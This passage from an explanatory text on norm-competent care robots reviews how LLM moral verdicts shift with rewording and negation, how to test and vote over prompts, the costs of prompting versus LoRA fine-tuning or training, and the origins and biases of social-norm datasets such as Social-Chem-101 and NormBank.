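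Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude from the last three columns of the table that how a model is asked for a verdict matters more than anything else they varied. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. These columns come from 100 posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's first answers included 25 of each of the four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable, so the smaller sample has a larger share of posts on which verdicts flip easily. Comparisons between models on the same 100 posts are fairer, and there moving the instructions affected GPT-4.1 much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

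The free answers are also harder to measure, because a classifier had to sort them into the five verdicts. When two people did the same sorting, they agreed on only 66% of answers, though they agreed on 89% when deciding only whether the answer blamed the narrator. Even so, the drop in blame is too large to be a sorting error. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they had to pick a label, and in 9% when they could answer freely. A care robot may well use both formats, asking its model for a yes-or-no verdict internally and then chatting with the resident. It could then reassure the resident about an act that its software had just recorded as a breach.

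### "Should" and "should not"

Reversing the question is a stricter test than retelling a story, because a logically consistent model has to reverse its answer too. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate prompt, with "He should not rob the store". Two other versions added the goal of saving the daughter. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of about 27,000 answers.

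Agreeing with "should" counts as support for the action, and so does disagreeing with "should not". If *p*₀ is the share of answers that agree with "should" and *p*₁ the share that agree with "should not", support is *p*₀ in the first case and 1 − *p*₁ in the second. The difference between them is

*p*₀ − (1 − *p*₁) = *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1

which is zero for a consistent model. A larger audit by the same researchers, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covers 23 models and 39,975 answers. It uses the same four versions and, it seems, the same dilemmas, so it isn't independent confirmation. The table shows average support for the action in percent.

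| Models | "Should", 16 models | "Should not", 16 models | "Should", 23 models | "Should not", 23 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial | 25 | 34 | 25 | 40 |
| Chinese | 37 | 21 | 31 | 27 |
| Small open | 24 | 77 | 29 | 80 |

In the 16-model audit, small open models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time. They disagreed with roughly three quarters of the proposals, whether they were for or against the action, much as a program would if it printed "disagree" without reading the dilemma. The figures therefore don't mean that these models favour robbery when someone forbids it.

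People who read a sample of 198 answers found further evidence of this. Of 102 answers scored as support, 39 did not support the action, and in 25 of those 39 the model's reasoning opposed it. The model had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing its reasons, so it could not first work out what disagreeing with a statement containing "not" would imply.

For commercial models, the averages understate the instability because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Adding "not" to the proposal raised support among US models from 40% to 98% in the robbery case, but lowered support among commercial models from 41% to 7% in the medical dilemmas.

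The test also faces a logical objection, because someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can reject both "should" and "should not" without contradiction. Elkins and Chun reply that only one of the 198 answers took this position. That may answer the objection for robbery, but many actions in a care home, such as bringing flowers, are allowed without being required. A builder should therefore reverse "Is this allowed?" into "Is this forbidden?", since exactly one of the two is true whenever the norms determine the answer.

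### Words that sound like obligations

Single words can also mislead a model. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), Park, Lee and Choi added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to 445 everyday sentences that they regarded as containing no obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as expressing an obligation and 98% of the altered ones. Adding "not" to the word left GPT-4o's figure at 98%. Across the models tested, "must" had the strongest effect on such sentences and "have to" the weakest. A robot with this bias might treat a resident's remark "you must try the soup" as an order.

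Part of the effect may come from the question, which asked whether the sentence was "deontic", a term linguists sometimes apply to any sentence that uses "must" to tell someone what to do. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added word. Some other models still answered yes more often with it. In another test, which used 110 short scenarios about someone unable to fulfil an obligation, the added words made no consistent difference to whether models judged that the obligation still held. The bias therefore seems to affect how models label isolated sentences more than how they reason about a conflict.

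### Whether people are any steadier

People are also sensitive to wording. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people reverse their choices when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than a person. Showing that would require people to judge the same reworded cases, a comparison that neither the Reddit study nor the two audits of "should not" included.

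Park and colleagues found that adding a single word such as "must" to everyday sentences biased both people and GPT-4o towards seeing an obligation, but people much more weakly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the added word raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of their dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each. People became more willing to break the rule by 8 percentage points when the text spelled out the benefit, by about 11 when it described the suffering, and by 12 when it involved someone close. Most models shifted by about as much, but most responded most strongly to the benefit, while people responded most strongly to closeness. Twenty dilemmas are too few to measure this precisely, and all three changes may be relevant to the verdict. On the present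 evidence, GPT-4o was worse than people at discounting words like "must", but it is not known whether models are also worse at discounting the other kinds of rewording.

### A test that a builder can run

Whatever people do, a builder needs to know how often the chosen model and prompt will flip in the setting where the robot will work. The studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect cases from the setting, including borderline ones, and have people who know its norms agree on the verdicts. For each case, also write a version in which a relevant fact changes the right verdict.
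2. Run each prompt several times unchanged, to measure the noise.
3. Paraphrase each prompt about ten times, and have somebody who knows the setting check that nothing relevant has changed.
4. Reverse the question from "allowed" to "forbidden", and swap the order in which the prompt lists the answers.
5. Vary the format, for instance by asking for the reasons first or by moving the instructions.
6. Count the flips for each kind of change separately, and compare them with the noise.

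The altered facts in the first step are essential because a model that answers "forbidden" to everything never changes its verdict, so it would score perfectly on consistency but be useless as a carer. The check in the third step matters too. Two reviewers examined 100 of the rewritten Reddit posts and found that all kept the core conflict, but 6% failed some other check, for example by changing the tone.

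There are several ways to count flips. Suppose ten paraphrases of the tray question produce seven "yes" answers and three "no". Ten answers form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and the answers differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of them, so the pairwise flip rate is 21/45, or 47%. This is the chance that two robots would give different answers if each used a different wording picked at random from the ten. Counting the answers that differ from the majority gives 30%. If the prompt in use is one of the three that produce "no", seven of the other nine (78%) produce a different answer. All three figures are correct, so a reported flip rate means little without the counting method.

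An average over many cases can hide one where the verdict depends on the wording. If all ten wordings give the same answer in 19 other cases, the average rate of disagreement between pairs of wordings is only 2.3% over the 20 cases, although the robot's behaviour at the resident's door still depends heavily on the wording. The builder should therefore look at each case where the wordings disagree. A test that finds no flips also needs a fair number of cases, because even if none of 100 independent cases flips, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

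### Taking a majority vote

If the wording matters, the software could ask the same question in several ways and go with the majority. Suppose five prompts are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

If the five prompts make independent errors, the majority vote raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. If they all fail on the same cases, the majority fails on them too, and accuracy stays at 80%. Real prompts will usually fall between these extremes. For example, if all five fail together in 10% of cases and their other errors are independent, the majority is right about 89% of the time.

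Shared errors are a serious concern for norms because the five prompts go to the same model. A paraphrase would probably not have corrected a misjudgement like GPT-4.5's about reading in church. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each prompt produces the right answer to a question only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 32% of the time.

The size of the majority also helps show how reliable the verdict is. With five independent prompts that are each right 80% of the time, the vote splits three to two in about 26% of cases. If the robot asks a person whenever that happens and otherwise acts, it will act wrongly in 0.7% of all cases. But when the prompts share the same errors, they agree on the wrong answer, and the robot acts on it without asking. Voting also multiplies the number of queries, which adds expense and delay.

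Pooling answers can make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), five models judged which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model saw six sets of examples, with every pair in both orders. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the ranking of the seven kinds or the places where no ranking fitted. This criterion is strict, since swapping two neighbours in the ranking counts as a change. But for Grok, on one set, physical harm fell from first place to sixth.

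When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all sets and both orders, four of the five models produced a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The models answered without reasoning first and might do better with it. Still, a builder who pools answers should keep the individual ones, because the pooled verdict doesn't show how unstable they were.

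### What the prompt writer has to know

Running the test takes knowledge of the setting, the model and test design. Only someone who knows the care home can tell whether "the door is ajar" is a trivial detail or the residents' usual way of inviting people in. Knowing the model includes knowing how the word "must" or the position of the instructions affects its output. Test design includes measuring noise and keeping some cases back for a final check. A care manager is likely to know the setting, and an engineer the other two, so they probably have to write the prompts together.

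General advice on prompting is a poor substitute for testing. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on choices between two options in medicine, law and private life. The researchers reworded the scenarios to stress a different value, make one option's effects sound more immediate, or make the option itself more vivid. These changes flipped 22–32% of decisions, depending on the model. Telling the models to judge objectively raised the rate to 51–53%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised it.

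Two coin tosses disagree 50% of the time, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the answers altogether rather than just making the models a little more suggestible. Larger models may respond better. Some of the rewordings are also open to dispute. One turns a post with a harmful ideology into a contested idea that invites debate, which arguably changes the facts. In the same study, plain paraphrases of the scenarios flipped 18% to 22% of decisions, so these small models were inconsistent even without such changes.

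Hwang and colleagues reduced the flips to between 13% and 21% by combining an instruction with changes to the model's internal activity while it reads the prompt. This method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

Worked examples are easier to add, and they helped against the bias from modal words as they did in the logic tests. With two positive and two negative examples in the prompt, the six models tested by Park and colleagues wrongly labelled an average of 41% of everyday sentences as obligations, down from 88%. The average fell to 28% when the prompt also asked for reasoning. The negative examples showed the models that a word such as "must" isn't enough to make a sentence an obligation, but choosing those examples required knowing about the bias beforehand.

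Automatic prompt optimisation could take over some of this work. A program generates many versions of a prompt, often using a language model, scores each on a set of labelled cases, keeps the best and repeats. It can find wordings that suit a particular model even if nobody knows why they work. It still needs labelled cases from people who know the setting, and a score that rewards the right thing. If the score counts only correct answers in one format, the optimiser may settle on a prompt that fails in another, so the score should also penalise verdicts that change with the format.

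The score of the best prompt can overstate its accuracy. Suppose an optimiser tries 20 prompts on 50 cases, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best will score close to 90% by luck alone. The builder therefore has to test the winner on cases that the optimiser never used. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here tried an optimiser on verdicts about norms, so it is not known whether one would reduce flips or only raise the score on the cases it used.

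Newer models do not reliably reduce the need for careful prompting. Elkins and Chun also calculated the largest gap in support across all four versions of each dilemma and averaged it over the dilemmas. A score of 0 is perfectly stable and 1 is a complete reversal. GPT-5.1 scored 0.18 and its successor GPT-5.2 scored 0.37, although the margins of error overlap. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, but reasoning did not help everywhere. Four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on their balanced sample, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still flipped 19% of their verdicts.

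None of these studies covers the leading models of autumn 2026, which may be steadier. A builder can find out by running the same test on them, and should repeat it whenever the model changes. Companies can update hosted models without notice, so a stable prompt may become unstable within months.

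## Choosing between prompting, fine-tuning and training, and what each costs

A builder with a tested prompt still has to choose a model and a place to run it. The easiest choice is a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers and costs a small amount per token. The builder can also download an open model, whose weights are public, and run it on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that language models usually run on. Two other options are to fine-tune an open model on examples of norms or to train a new model from scratch.

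In 2024, Savarimuthu and colleagues listed the cost of prompting, fine-tuning and training among the main obstacles. Training from scratch is still far too expensive for most developers, but prompting and fine-tuning have become much cheaper. The table gives rough figures for a company with 25 care robots that each make 1,000 norm checks a day. The figures are based on a GPU rental price of $2 an hour and estimated setup times.

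| Route | Hardware | Skill | Setup time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model | An internet connection | Writing and testing prompts | Days | $7.50 to $600 a day |
| Running an open model | One GPU | The same, plus running a server | One or two weeks | About $48 a day |
| Fine-tuning an open model | One or two GPUs | The same, plus machine learning and preparing data | An hour of training, weeks of preparation | A few dollars for training, then as for an open model |
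| Training from scratch | A hundred GPUs or more | A specialist team | Months | At least $67,000 for a small model |

### What a day of norm checks costs

Suppose each check sends the model 2,000 tokens, containing the house's norms, a description of the scene and the question. The model returns 200 tokens with a verdict and a short reason. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out in autumn 2026. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), which itemises the cost of the AI work behind it. The daily bill is then:

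- 25 × 1,000 × 2,000 = 50 million tokens in, at $2 per million: $100
- 25 × 1,000 × 200 = 5 million tokens out, at $10 per million: $50

That makes $150 a day, or 0.6 cents per check. The total changes a great deal with the design:

| Design | Million tokens in | Million tokens out | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short check | 50 | 5 | $150 |
| Five prompts per check | 250 | 25 | $750 |
| 2,000 tokens out, because the model reasons at length | 50 | 50 | $600 |
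| Five prompts, each with long reasoning | 250 | 250 | $3,000 |
| 90% of checks answered from stored norms | 5 | 0.5 | $15 |
| One short check with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 5 | $7.50 |

Long reasoning is expensive because providers bill reasoning tokens as output, even if the robot uses only the verdict. But the robots don't need long reasoning or a five-prompt vote for every check. If they make one short check each time and send only the 5% that are doubtful or serious to five reasoning prompts, the extra checks cost 12 cents each and the total is $300 a day.

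Caching also lowers the cost. The provider stores the part of a prompt that stays the same and charges less to read it again. For Sonnet 5.5, that price is $0.10 per million tokens instead of $2. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are instructions and norms that all the robots share, the $150 falls to about $80.

The choice of model affects the cost even more. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of this length, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. The same 25,000 checks cost $7.50 with Haiku and $600 with Fable. No study described here has tested either model on norms, so a builder would have to test Haiku for accuracy and flips before relying on it.

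The price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) used list prices from October 2026 to calculate the cost of agents that answer questions about data. A task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, an open model. Having several agents work on each task multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model. A norm check with one question and one answer is cheap, but an agent that searches manuals, consults a second agent and revises its plan uses many times as many tokens.

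### Delay

A robot also has to wait for the model to check each action. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes 2 seconds and a 2,000-token answer takes 20, plus the time to send and read the prompt. Over 1,000 checks a day, a robot that stands still while it waits would lose 33 minutes with short answers and more than five and a half hours with long ones. Long reasoning before every action is therefore impractical even for a builder who can afford it.

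A majority vote over five prompts is expensive but takes little longer than a single prompt, because the robot sends all five at the same time and waits only for the slowest. Anthropic offers a fast mode for some of its larger models that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. With Claude Opus 5.5, this could cut a 20-second answer to 8 seconds and would raise the cost of 25,000 reasoned checks from $1,200 to $2,400 a day. Anthropic also gives a 50% discount on queries that can wait. A robot at a resident's door needs its answer too soon to use this discount, but a builder can use it for tests before deployment.

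Sometimes the robot can ask early, for instance while it is still in the corridor. It then has to check on arrival that the facts haven't changed, since a resident who was awake may have fallen asleep.

### Storing norms to avoid queries

Like Rosie after the scissors request, a robot can answer familiar questions from stored norms and query the model only about unfamiliar ones. Looking up a stored norm takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. If memory covers 90% of checks, the daily bill falls from $150 to $15, and if it covers 50%, the bill falls to $75. The share in a real care home is unknown, but in a simulated town of 25 characters, *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) reduced repeated queries and brought the cost down to 42.7% of the original, although it left the characters' reactions and reflections untouched.

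The robot has to store the conditions along with the verdict. "The robot may enter room 12 to collect the tray" is unsafe to reuse if the model gave that answer when the resident was awake. A safer record would permit entry after knocking if the resident is awake and nobody is giving personal care, and would include the date and source. The software can then reuse the record only when it has established that both conditions hold, and query the model or a person otherwise. An expiry date forces periodic rechecks.

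Even a careful record may omit a condition that nobody thought of. Suppose 1% of the 22,500 stored answers are wrong where a new query would have been right. Storing answers then adds 225 errors a day and saves $135, or 60 cents per error. With Haiku 5.5, the saving is only 3 cents per error. As models become cheaper, saving money is a weaker reason to store norms, and the main benefit is speed.

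### Running an open model

Builders can use an open model without owning a GPU, because many companies host them. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) found that providers charged $0.17 to $0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. At those prices, the 5 million output tokens a day in the example would cost $0.85 to $3, compared with $50 for Sonnet 5.5. Input tokens are charged separately.

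If the company runs the model itself, it has to process an average of about 640 tokens a second, most of them input, which a GPU processes much faster than output. One server GPU can probably handle this for a model with 8 or 9 billion weights, though it may fall behind at busy times. Renting one around the clock costs $48 a day, less than Sonnet 5.5 but more than Haiku 5.5. A GPU bought for $2,000 and used for three years would cost less than $2 a day plus electricity. But an hour a week of an engineer's time on the server, at $70 an hour, would add $10 a day, which is more than Haiku's total daily cost.

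At this scale, price alone is a weak reason to run a model in the building. Better reasons are that descriptions of residents in their bedrooms never leave the premises, the robots keep working when the internet fails, and no company can update the model without notice.

However, models small enough for one modest GPU are often less reliable. In the tests of "should" and "should not", for example, small open models tended to disagree with both. But *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) compared models' advice on Danish social dilemmas with solutions written by people, and smaller open models agreed with the human solutions more than larger ones did. The best was a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. Its advantage was probably partly due to style, because it gave short, general advice like that of the human writers, while the larger models' advice often had a similar intent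 but added specific details that did not match.

### Low-rank adaptation

Much of a language model consists of matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix that takes in 4,096 numbers and produces 4,096 has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021) and known by that name, leaves the original matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. The adapted model uses

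*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

At rank 8, *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Their product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so every weight can change, but the changes are not independent. *A* reduces the 4,096 input numbers to eight, and *B* computes the correction from those eight. This works well if the new task needs only a fairly simple adjustment to what the model can already do. After training, a developer can add *BA* to *W* once, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

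LoRA mainly saves memory during training. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the usual training method also stores two running averages for every value it trains, one of its gradient (which shows how changing the value would affect the error) and one of the gradient squared. In a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone fill 16 gigabytes, and storing a gradient and two averages for each weight at the same precision raises the total to 64. LoRA stores these extra values only for the thin matrices, so the total is a little over 16 gigabytes plus working space. The frozen weights still have to fit in memory. This is why, for GPT-3 with its 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trained values 10,000-fold but the memory only threefold.

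Recent projects needed little hardware. *Less Is Moral* (2026) adapted an 8-billion-weight Llama model to detect moral themes in text. The number of values it trained was only 0.56% of the model's weight count, and training took about an hour on two GPUs, which would cost $4 at the assumed rental price. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adapted three models with 9 to 12 billion weights to examples of following or breaking norms, using a 20-gigabyte share of a single GPU. The largest would take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the researchers presumably loaded it in compressed form. For models of this size, GPU memory is no longer much of an obstacle, and labelled examples usually cost far more than computing.

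### When fine-tuning on norms helps

Fine-tuning teaches a model the norms as they stood when people labelled the examples. If a care home moves the end of visiting hours from eight to nine after the builder has trained the model, the robot may keep telling visitors to leave at eight. Putting the new rule in the prompt may not be enough, given GPT-4o's trouble with norms that went against common sense. Retraining costs a few dollars of computing, but also requires corrected examples and another round of tests. The thin matrices work only with the model the builder trained them on, so switching to a newer model also means training again.

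It therefore makes sense to fine-tune only for skills that change slowly, such as recognising a breach or answering in a fixed format, and to keep house rules in memory or the prompt.

*NORMCRAFT* (2026) provides the clearest comparison between training and prompting. It trained small models to write down the cultural norms relevant to a question, which another model then used to answer it. A 4-billion-weight model answered 97.7% of 2,315 questions correctly when a trained 9-billion-weight model supplied the norms, and 96.2% when its prompt contained solved examples instead. The difference is about 35 questions, and the researchers do not claim that it is statistically significant. The generated norms raised the scores of ten of the eleven answering models tested and slightly lowered the score of the other, a 27-billion-weight model.

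The size of the model that writes the norms also mattered. On SafeWorld, a separate test, the trained 9-billion-weight model covered more of the expected norms than an untrained 27-billion-weight model on two of three types of question (78.4% to 77.6% and 76.3% to 64.5%), but fewer on the third (76.3% to 85.9%). Training reduced coverage on one type of question for all three of the smaller models, and the 2-billion-weight model fell from 64.7% to 51.7%. A builder who trains the smallest model to save money may therefore make it worse at some types of question.

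Results on related tasks are mixed. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) used LoRA to train models to judge who may see sensitive information. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model matched Grok-2, a much larger commercial model from 2024, and did better than a 14-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. But both adapted models became less accurate on requests from supervisors, so a model can improve overall while getting worse for one group of users.

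*Fair Like Us?* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models on human judgements about how to divide things fairly. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, improved on some tasks only because it learned to give the most common human answer, without distinguishing fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, lost more than 40% of its accuracy on tasks that involved comparison. The paper attributes these results to the small size of the available datasets, not to fine-tuning in general. A care robot trained on a few hundred examples, most of them labelled "allowed", could similarly learn to answer "allowed" in every case.

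Training examples can be more effective when they also name the moral concern at stake. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) adapted models with 7 and 8 billion weights to predict ethical judgements and write short moral rules. Performance improved when the examples taught the model to identify the concern before giving its answer. However, Li and colleagues found that practice on known norms does little to help a model learn new ones by watching.

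Fine-tuning is most likely to be worthwhile when the robots make the same kind of check many times, a small model has to run on site, and several hundred or more good examples exist. A builder should first test how well prompting with examples works, since it came within 1.5 percentage points of the trained system in *NORMCRAFT*.

### Training from scratch

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token of text. A small model with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, would therefore need 4.8 × 10²² operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 33,000 hours, so a hundred of them would take two weeks. Renting the GPUs would cost $67,000 for one successful run, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. Developers today often train models of this size on at least ten times as much text.

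A model trained from scratch would probably be worse than an open model that anyone can download free. It would also contain no more information about the care home, because nobody has written down the home's norms in the training text. Training from scratch therefore rarely makes sense for someone building a norm-competent agent. The 2024 warning about prohibitive cost still applies to this route.

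### How far falling prices help

Savarimuthu and colleagues based their warning about the cost of prompting on *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation in which language models controlled 25 characters in a small virtual town. The characters planned their days, talked to each other and reflected on their memories. Simulating two days of game time cost thousands of dollars. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) assumed a total of $2,000 and 16 active hours a day, or $2.50 per character per game hour, and estimated that each character would cost about $25 an hour in real time. The robots in the running example cost $6 a day each. The comparison is loose because the robots do much less with the model than the characters did, but prices have clearly fallen a long way.

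How fast the price of using a model falls depends on what is measured. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of hard science questions at about 30 cents per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents per question.

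Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a similar approach for April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price fell five- to tenfold a year. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used, because a reasoning model with a low price per token may still cost more if it writes many tokens. They also found that running the leading models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as developers made the models larger and had them reason for longer.

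*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks list prices across the market, adjusted for model capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at equal capability fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error, but it did not fall in the last seven months. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Almost all the improvement came from new models that were more capable at a similar price.

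The price per finished task is less certain. In August 2026, the first version of *The Price of Intelligence* claimed that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu withdrew the claim in the November version, whose estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used per task, taken in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall.

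These estimates suggest that builders who keep the same model save little, and those who always move to the leading model may pay more each year. The large savings come from switching to the cheapest model that is good enough, which businesses seem to be doing. Fortune (2026) reported that the average price American companies paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, and that the share of their usage going to the leading models also fell.

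None of the price studies tested models on social norms, so nobody knows how fast the cost of a reliable norm check is falling. It may well be falling more slowly than the headline figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. If recognising a familiar norm is an easy task that cheap models already do well, much of the fall in its price may already have happened.

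Switching models also means repeating the tests for accuracy and flips, but the queries cost little. With 200 cases, ten wordings of each and five runs per wording, the test takes 10,000 queries. At Sonnet 5.5's prices they cost $60, or $30 with the discount for queries that don't need an immediate answer. The builder can reuse the labelled cases as long as the norms haven't changed.

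## Collecting norm data for a domain or a culture

People who know the norms have to supply both the labelled cases for such tests and the examples for fine-tuning. Savarimuthu and colleagues list the shortage of such data among their five obstacles. Researchers have already published several large collections of norms, so a builder should first check what they contain and whose norms they describe.

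### What one record looks like

Social-Chem-101 contains 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". To build it, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of everyday stories. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, read each situation and wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind, as if explaining the basics to a five-year-old. Workers then filled in a form about each rule. Here is how a form for the blender might look, with invented entries chosen from the real options:

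| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Making a smoothie before my flatmates wake up |
| Rule | It is rude to run a blender at 5am |
| Action | Running a blender at 5am |
| Judgement of the action | Bad |
| Type of rule | Social norm |
| Moral concern | Care or harm |
| Share of people who probably agree | About 75–90% |
| Legality | Legal |
| Cultural pressure | Against |

The entry for cultural pressure helps to separate norms from mere habits. The entry for the type of rule helps a builder filter out advice and remarks such as "It is nice to be tall", which the collection also includes. Workers only guessed the share of people who agree with a rule. Most rules have a form from just one worker, since the collection has 365,000 completed forms for 292,000 rules.

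*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) takes its norms from Social-Chem-101 and adds a choice between two actions. Crowdworkers wrote about 14,000 seven-sentence stories, of which 12,000 remained after checking. In one, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her on the leash for an hour, after which she flops on the floor at home, or let her run free, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control. Both actions achieve his goal, so an agent can learn from the story to look for an acceptable way to pursue a goal it already has.

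Stories written to order can contain clues that real situations lack. Emelin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good actions from bad ones in such stories. It was right 79% to 84% of the time from the action alone, without seeing the norm, and about 99% of the time when it also saw the consequence. The writers tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, so the classifier only needed to recognise a happy ending. Anyone who commissions such stories should check how well a model scores without the norm in the prompt.

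*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) uses stories that people had already written for their own reasons. It contains 32,766 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from the comments. In one post, the writer shut the door on a salesperson who had not yet said a word, and all seven commenters who gave a verdict blamed the salesperson. Each record keeps the number of votes for each verdict, so the counts can be used to tell disputed cases from clear ones. But half of the posts have eight verdicts or fewer, which is too few to measure a division of opinion precisely.

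A second part of Scruples has 10,000 pairs of actions, and at least five crowdworkers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. For example, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Comparisons like this could help an agent judge how strongly people feel about a norm, which it needs to know when two norms conflict.

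For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers a setting and a behaviour and asked under what conditions people would expect the behaviour, accept it or find it out of place. For example, people expect a customer in a café to drink coffee, but they don't expect it of a barista who is working. The collection has 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each. This format is the closest to what a care robot needs, because whether the robot may enter a room depends on who is inside and what they are doing.

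For *NormDial*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 4,231 conversations in Chinese and English. Every turn is labeled as following a given norm, violating it or having nothing to do with it.

### Whose norms they are

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Chem-101 | 137 crowdworkers, 94% of whom had spent ten or more years in the US | English |
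| Moral Stories | Crowdworkers, using norms from Social-Chem-101 | English |
| Scruples | Reddit users in 2018 and 2019, and crowdworkers for the pairs | English |
| NormBank | Crowdworkers in the US in 2022 | English |
| NormDial | ChatGPT, with corrections by people who know Chinese or American life well | Chinese and English |

Four of the five datasets are in English and mostly reflect life in the United States. Nobody knows where the Reddit commenters live, but *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* cites research finding that the forum largely matches American values. These datasets therefore have the most data on American norms, which the study of 555 American scenarios showed that models already predict well.

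They don't represent all Americans equally either. Of the workers who built Social-Chem-101, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black. Women and people in cities tended to guess that more people would agree with a rule. A builder can't correct for such differences with the public files, which leave out the workers' demographics. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to get the gender, age and income of the 50 people who had judged each of 400 rules from the dataset's creators.

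A majority vote can also remove correct information about a minority. One NormBank worker wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, and another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. When Ziems and colleagues had other people check a sample of the records, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. Some of the rest are probably mistakes, but others may be true norms that most checkers didn't know.

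### How many judgements a country needs

Repeating the American study in another country, with the same 555 scenarios and about 40 ratings of each, would take about 22,200 ratings (555 × 40). Doing so in twenty countries would take about 444,000.

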